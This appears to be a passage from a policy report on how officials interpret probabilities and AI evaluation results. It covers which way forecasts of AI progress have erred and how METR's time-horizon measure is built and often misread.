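Friedman and colleagues marked the answers with Brier scores. The Brier score of an estimate is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. An estimate of 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while an estimate of 70% scores 0.09 and 0.49. Raising an estimate from 70% to 90% therefore improves the score by 0.08 if the statement is true and worsens it by 0.32 if it is false.

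The officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used words. Their estimates were also more extreme, averaging 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used words. This extra certainty accounted for the whole difference in accuracy.

Part of the gap may come from the method. To compare the two groups, the researchers had to turn each word into a number, and an official who wrote "almost certain" may have meant a different number. The gap shrank to between 6% and 8% under two other ways of converting the words. It was also concentrated among the worst estimators, and the better half showed no significant difference between words and numbers.

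These experiments suggest that the risk of overconfidence is greater for people who come up with numerical estimates than for people who read them. A minister who reads that a model completed 60% of a set of tasks is like the officials who read about the raid. An adviser who is asked for the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack next year, and writes down 90%, is at greater risk.

Practice at estimating seems to make officials less overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence, although the reduction may not last. Most security agencies don't collect the data needed to measure their own staff's overconfidence.

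### Whether policymakers notice the margin of error

AI test results are usually measurements rather than guesses, so studies of how officials read research findings are closer to the AI case. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people, most of whom they met at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops or at the two banks' headquarters. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff.

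Vivalt and Coville asked each participant to estimate how much an aid programme would raise school enrolment and to assign probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then showed participants new results, which they had varied at random, and asked for a second estimate. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but even before seeing any results they expected larger effects and were more certain of them. Their overconfidence therefore did not come from the figures in the experiment.

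A standard rule determines how far a new result should move someone's estimate. Suppose a person expects an effect of *m*, with variance *v*, and a study finds *y*, with variance *w*. The new estimate should be *m* + *k*(*y* − *m*), where *k* = *v*/(*v* + *w*). A more precise study has a smaller *w*, which makes *k* larger.

For example, an official might expect a gain of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study might find a gain of 5. If the study's 95% confidence interval extends 2 points on either side of its result, *k* is about 0.49 and the official should move to about 3.5. If the interval extends 5 points on either side, *k* is about 0.13 and the official should move only to about 2.4.

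Vivalt and Coville came close to measuring technocratic confidence directly. They found that people paid too little attention to how precise a result was, so they gave vague results too much weight compared with precise ones. People also changed their views more when results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six typical studies, someone with both biases would think a programme about 9% more effective than the evidence implied. Their 95% range would be 2.2 percentage points wide when it should be 3.2.

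But the finding about confidence intervals is shaky. Only one of the three main comparisons showed a difference that chance would not easily explain. And 45% of the answers implied that people had moved away from the new evidence or overshot it, so many participants may have misunderstood the exercise or struggled with the sliders.

People did respond to wide intervals when real money was involved. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to that program. By a rough calculation, they would have allocated 14.5 points less if they had read the intervals correctly.

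The biases did not differ significantly between policymakers and researchers. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference, but the result gives no reason to think that expert advisers read error margins much better than the ministers they advise.

### Evidence that contradicts a politician's views

Officials in Vivalt and Coville's experiment may have hoped that a programme worked, but the question was not partisan. Baekgaard and colleagues tested what happens when the question is partisan. In November 2014 they invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Danish councillors run schools, elderly care and other services, and they constantly argue about how much of this work private firms should do.

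The councillors saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two invented schools, and had to say which school did better. Working out the percentages gave a clear answer, since 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other. When the schools had neutral names, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no difference.

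When the schools were labelled as public or private, councillors' political views strongly affected whether they answered correctly. The results of this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance implied that councillors with the strongest views would answer correctly 84% to 98% of the time when the figures supported their views, but only 38% to 61% of the time when the figures contradicted them.

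In a third experiment, councillors saw one, three or five comparisons that all pointed the same way. The extra evidence did not narrow the gap in correct answers between the private provider's strongest supporters and opponents. When the private provider was better, the gap grew from 28 percentage points with one comparison to 50 with five. This was mainly because the supporters improved, from 77% to 92%, while the opponents changed little. When the public provider was better, the gap grew by about as much, but that increase could have been chance.

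Baekgaard and colleagues didn't measure how sure the councillors were, and they allowed no "don't know" answers, so some of the errors may have been guesses. Councillors also had to turn raw counts into rates themselves, which made errors unusually easy to make. Far fewer would probably have chosen the wrong school if they had been shown "84%" and "75%". But the experiment shows that a clear number doesn't settle an argument among politicians. A legislator who already thinks AI is overhyped could similarly misread a page of high scores.

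Christensen and Moynihan tried to reduce this bias by making people justify their assessments of public and private services. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, they report that Danish local politicians resisted the treatment more than the public did. The public's improvement came mainly from people with a strong interest in politics, whom one might expect to behave most like politicians. Christensen and Moynihan therefore suspect that politicians learn to stick to their positions by doing the job.

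### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials who publish figures often leave out the uncertainty because they think it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 members of the public. In one, participants read an estimate that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

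Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number very slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while a caveat in words lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the headline rate of 3.9% considered the figure less certain but did not trust it less.

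This is reassuring for a statistics office, but less so for anyone who hopes that a range will make readers doubt a weak figure. In one experiment, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. In another, an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Readers trusted the number about as much as when the article gave no range, even though the true fall could have been tiny or nearly twice the headline figure.

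Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow without more context. Their participants were not officials, who may have more experience with statistics. But Vivalt and Coville's participants, most of whom worked with evidence professionally, also gave too little weight to the width of an interval.

### Formats for reporting AI results

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave officials AI test results in different formats and measured what they concluded, though our search was brief. The closest work we found is *The Trust Paradox* (2026), which is about how computer science researchers judge AI leaderboards. Any advice on how to present AI results to ministers therefore relies on evidence from other fields.

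Percentages have the best support among officials as a replacement for vague words. They remove the kind of confusion that Kent and Kennedy encountered, and in these experiments they never clearly made officials keener to act. No experiment here shows that they improve decisions. If an agency has to use words, it should test them on readers before defining them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built word lists from how people understood each term. People understood these lists better than those the UN's climate panel and the American and British intelligence services were using.

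Giving the sample size may convey a study's precision better than giving a confidence interval. In a further experiment, Vivalt and Coville asked online workers how many tokens they would pay to see studies of varying precision. Given their earlier estimates, the workers should have offered about 40 tokens for the most precise study and 5 for the least. They offered 22 and 17 when shown confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when shown sample sizes, which is closer but still far off. They would also pay more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, although the two contain the same information.

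AI testers could easily report sample sizes. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network in all 12 of its attempts, which a briefing might shorten to "100%". But if the attempts were independent, a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. An official who reads "12 out of 12" gets at least some hint that the true rate could be below 100%.

A numerical range beside the main figure does little harm to trust, and readers notice it, so testers have little reason to leave it out. On this evidence, though, a range alone won't make officials as doubtful as they should be. Testers could add a sentence explaining what the range allows, for instance that METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview fits both a model that can handle one long working day and one that can handle more than a working week. That seems sensible, but it is only a recommendation,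 as is giving politicians rates they don't have to calculate. The wording also needs some care, because Van der Bles and colleagues' results suggest that a general warning that a score "could be higher or lower" may reduce trust in a precise result as much as in a poor one.

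## Which way forecasts of AI progress have been wrong

A test result describes AI only as it was on the day of the test. Laws and procurement programmes take years to have an effect, so officials also need forecasts. If past forecasts of AI have usually erred in the same direction, officials can allow for that even before better tests exist.

### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years checking experts' predictions about politics and economics and published the results in 2005. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes how each participant divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts.

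The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. The experts fell into two groups. One did no better than chance, and worse than chance on long-range questions. The other did better, but even these experts barely beat rules such as "always predict no change", according to Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*.

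Tetlock called the less accurate forecasters hedgehogs and the more accurate ones foxes, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explained most events with one big idea, while foxes drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Hedgehogs were also more confident. Someone with one big idea can usually make the latest news fit it, and so grows more certain without becoming more accurate.

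Overconfidence can cancel out an expert's knowledge. Suppose an expert always claims to be 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time. The expert's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score a person who knows nothing would get by always answering 50%. The expert would score 0.21 by claiming 70%.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most questions concerned events less than a year away. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, and their most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. They tended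 to start from how often similar events had happened, then adjust in small steps as news came in. This works well for coups and elections, which have many precedents, but advances in AI have far fewer.

### How superforecasters, researchers and the public did on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity, including AI. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI in fact achieved:

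| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters especially. But all four results depended on the same advances in language models, so they are not independent surprises.

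The same people expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted a 2024 price of $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

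The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public through a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but the four-year error is less dramatic because it depends on a handful of problems.

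The panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026. It predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, starting from a record of 1.5 hours. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey also showed that superforecasters are no longer always the most cautious group. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

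The public also expects AI to improve. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, and the staff have better information as well as a financial interest in being right.

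### A mathematics problem solved decades early

AI researchers made their largest error about mathematics. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes large surveys of researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the median estimate in the 2023 survey was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven, each with a million-dollar prize). Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median date among more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 was about 2054. That was about four years later than in the 2023 survey, although AI had improved in the meantime.

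In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked, AI-found proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The researchers whose median was 2054 were each giving a date by which the chance of a solution reached 50%, so even someone who chose 2054 could have allowed some chance of one in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least even odds for 2030. But a solution in 2026 was earlier than nearly everyone in both groups expected.

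Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, gave only a 7% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, had called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

Researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median date for the full automation of occupations, which the survey asked about separately, was more than 69 years later. The two questions describe nearly the same world, so an official who relies on AI researchers' expectations could plan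 for the 2040s or for the next century, depending on which answer they read.

Researchers have not always underestimated AI progress. Six years after the 2016 survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's 32 milestones with what had happened and judged the researchers' overall view of the pace "just right". Most of the underestimates date from the period since large language models took off.

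### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared how well several groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, that experts had underestimated it by less, and that only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic.

Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he had joined the institute's panel and predicted that the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, but his forecast was still more than three years too slow. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

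Superforecasters also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had guessed $225 billion for the leading companies, which he thinks may prove too high.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Anyone who inferred from the errors in other forecasts that everything about AI would arrive earlier than forecast would have been wrong about these economic effects.

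### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some of the AI advances that company leaders predicted did not arrive on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five well-known predictions as settled by September 2026, and only one, about a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth miss was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's older forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

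The ledger includes only the "loudest" predictions, and it would count one that came true six months late as a miss, the same as one that never did. Todd's rule of thumb is more useful. He found that when company leaders predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. An error of that size matters much more to a company planning next quarter's budget than to a legislature that needs 18 months to pass a law.

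"AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025, is a more detailed case. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027, and it gives many figures with dates along the way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026 they put overall progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16.

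These percentages depend on how the predictions are averaged. The 65% came from grouping similar predictions before averaging. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the two authors considered this method worse. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at between 70% and 90%.

Some of AI 2027's individual forecasts were too high and others too low. It forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario's graph of AI time horizons contained an error. Real progress was 66% as fast as the published curve predicted, but 104% as fast as the curve its model should have produced.

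The best-known scenario of extremely fast AI progress overestimated the pace, but its errors were far smaller than those of the researchers who expected a mathematical breakthrough in 2054.

### The November 2026 revision

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their expected dates later after publishing the scenario, then earlier again as 2026 went on. One milestone they track is when an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's August median was January 2030, and he thought there was a 10% chance it would take until 2070 or later.

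In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. In November, the forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

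Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their own model had badly underestimated the speedup. Even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

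They then extended several trends. A straight line through the recent rate of progress reached the milestone by the end of 2027, and so did a line through the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated. Extending the speed-ups that staff reported put the milestone in mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

This agreement is weaker than it looks because most of these methods rely on data about a single company. METR's range was also wide, and staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. But people who had forecast the pace of AI better than most, and had just seen their own model prove too slow, had good reason to shorten their estimates. The size of the change also shows how much a forecast can depend on information a company could have kept private.

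### Which questions get scored

Much of this record is biased by when forecasts can be checked. If someone says AI will solve a great mathematical problem around 2054, the forecast can turn out to be much too slow as early as 2026, but nobody can show that it was too fast until the 2050s. When Altman says something will happen this year, people can tell by next January if he was too fast. Researchers tend to give distant dates and company leaders near ones, so an early count will tend to make researchers look slow and leaders look hasty, even if both are equally good forecasters.

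Forecasts for a fixed date that has already passed avoid this difficulty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people who had predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025:

| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
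| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters came close on three benchmarks, counting programming, where they guessed too high, and they guessed too low on the other two. Unusually, half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But within the group, those who expected this early predicted the benchmarks no better than those who expected it later.

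Benchmarks dominate these surveys partly because organisers can score the questions easily and with little dispute. Forecasts may err in a different direction on things that are harder to score. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, examined a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Revenue has since grown much faster than people expected, while GDP and employment have roughly matched predictions.

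Risk is even harder to forecast. The 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and similar weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did. But OpenAI decides that rating itself, so it's only a rough measure of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate on the 38 scored questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk of human extinction. Officials therefore can't use forecasters' records on test scores to decide whose warnings to believe.

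There is strong evidence that forecasters have recently underestimated AI's abilities, especially in mathematics and hacking. There is much weaker evidence that they have underestimated its effects on the world. These people forecast as a job or a hobby, so their errors are not direct evidence about ministers.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd first explains his errors by how he judged trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older, slower rate. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, but progress stayed fast. Expecting an unusual period to end is normally sensible, and close to what makes superforecasters good at predicting geopolitics.

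The panel's predictions for the end of 2026 fit the same explanation. If AI can handle 1.5-hour tasks in April and this length doubles every seven months, the long-run rate, it will reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is exactly the median expert's answer. At the faster recent rate, doubling every three and a half months, it would reach about eight hours. The panel's answer is what someone who trusted only the older trend would have given, though the panelists may not have made this calculation.

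Even a forecaster who knew about both trends made this mistake. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revises a forecast that its author, who works at METR, made in January 2026. The forecast was that AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and the author had added a little in case the faster one continued. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor. The margin of error was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the author now considered the forecast of 24 hours much too low and guessed more than 100.

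Todd also misread benchmark scores by treating every percentage point as equal. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. His mistake is related to exponential-growth bias, but scores can't keep doubling because they stop at 100%. A common solution is to track the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score.

On FrontierMath, whether extrapolating the odds of a correct answer beats extrapolating the percentages depends on the starting point. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% over roughly a year, which multiplied the odds by about 34. If the odds had kept growing at the same rate, the score would have reached 91% nine months later. A straight line through the percentages gives 70%, and the real score was 94%. But OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% at the end of 2024, and from that starting point both methods give about 54%. When forecasters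 have so few points to choose from, the choice of scale matters less than the first comparison suggests.

The third error was to assume a wide gap between answering test problems and discovering anything new. Todd had thought that solving FrontierMath's problems, which have known answers, might not lead to original insights. This doubt was reasonable, and the Stanford guide raised a similar one about GPQA. But forecasters were badly wrong about mathematics if they concluded that models lacked a broader ability just because no one had proved they had it.

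This is a problem for the view that trusting numbers misleads people. FrontierMath was an early sign of what AI was about to do, and Todd was wrong because he discounted it. But similar doubts about how quickly test scores would lead to economic growth have so far been justified.

Epoch AI found further reasons for the errors in forecasters' written explanations. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had ignored the trend and only remarked that the tasks were hard, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores could attract scrutiny. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would keep growing two or three times a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

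### Trend lines against judgement

Tetlock's experts struggled to beat simple rules, and so did the participants in the 2022 tournament. Individual participants failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

That result covers all 38 questions, and the institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A rule that predicts no change would have done very badly on AI benchmarks. The trend rule looks more promising for AI, but nobody seems to have properly compared it with human judgement on AI questions alone.

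In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing new AI with human forecasts from 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells forecasts by superforecasters.

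A comparison with current human forecasters had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is close to human performance, after thinking a year earlier that it was not. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) notes that people who extrapolate from trends had long expected AI to overtake the best humans in 2026 or 2027.

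Trend lines did worse in other cases. Some forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly to about 90% because scores on other benchmarks had, but they stopped short of that. The model that gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration METR found was also built on trends, and its forecast was too slow even though it was far more elaborate than a line on a graph.

Extending a trend also takes more judgement than its supporters sometimes admit, because someone has to choose the measure, the starting date and the level that counts as success. Kokotajlo brought his forecast forward in April partly because of faster measured progress and partly because he cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace programmers from three years to one. The cut was an informal judgement, made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

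An official should therefore ask for the trend first, then ask for a reason if a forecast is well below it. That the test is nearly saturated may be a good reason, but that progress usually slows down has been a poor one since 2024. The choice of measure matters at least as much. Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted in April that METR's time-horizon graph had flaws, but still considered it the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate programming. By August they were also using revenue and the speed-up of programmers' work, partly because nobody could say what time horizon AI would need to replace a programmer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

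## What the METR time-horizon graph can and cannot show

Kokotajlo and colleagues kept using METR's time-horizon graph while admitting its flaws, and many people with less training in statistics rely on it too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They also say it helped prompt calls for an AI slowdown from people including US Senator Bernie Sanders. The graph is a good test of how much can be concluded from a single measure, because METR has published its data, and METR staff and outsiders have looked hard for flaws.

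### How METR builds the graph

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The graph plots models' time horizons against their release dates, on a vertical scale where every doubling takes up the same height. The main version shows each model's horizon at a 50% success rate.

METR started with 170 tasks and later expanded the set to 228. Of these, 66 take a person only seconds, 157 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and five are machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours. Each task is self-contained, with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or failure.

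METR then hires people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the same tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

METR has each AI model attempt every task several times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate is therefore an average over tasks, and retrying a failed task often won't help.

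For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*bd*)), with *d* = log₂(*h*/*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the model's horizon, and *d* is the number of times *h* must be halved to reach *t*. The slope *b* determines how quickly the chance of success rises as tasks get shorter. METR's software finds the *h* and *b* that best fit the model's record of successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, *d* is zero and *p* is one half.

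Finally, METR plots every model's *h* against its release date and fits a straight line to the points, whose slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use the release dates to calculate the horizons, so nothing in the method forces the points to fall on a line.

### From 50% to 98%

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. The curve also gives horizons for higher success rates, which are much shorter. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 1.39. Reaching those odds takes 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 halvings of the task length, so the 80% horizon is about one hour.

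| Required success rate | Odds | Halvings from five hours | Longest task |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 5 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.3 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.7 | 24 minutes |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 6.5 | 3 minutes |

The same model could therefore appear in one briefing as able to do tasks that take most of a working day and in another as reliable only on three-minute tasks.

The last row deserves much less trust than the others because a modest error in the slope changes it much more. If the slope were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes and the 98% horizon 1.4 minutes. If it were 0.7, they would be 76 minutes and 6.4 minutes. The 80% figure changes by less than a factor of two, and the 98% figure by more than a factor of four.

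In January 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main authors, published a list of ways people misread it, and warned that METR's data cannot be used to estimate time horizons at 99% reliability or above. Measuring one would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, which is more than METR has across all lengths. Almost all of the tasks would also have to work properly. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

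A few failures on very easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated 50% horizon, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and those failures flatten all of it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment on the data for Claude Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed such tasks. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

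### Kwa's list of misreadings

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours. People often misread it as meaning that an AI model can work alone for five hours, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

It is also a mistake to treat a model's time horizon as precise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

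Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon in software would correspond to between three and eight minutes of this kind of computer use. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

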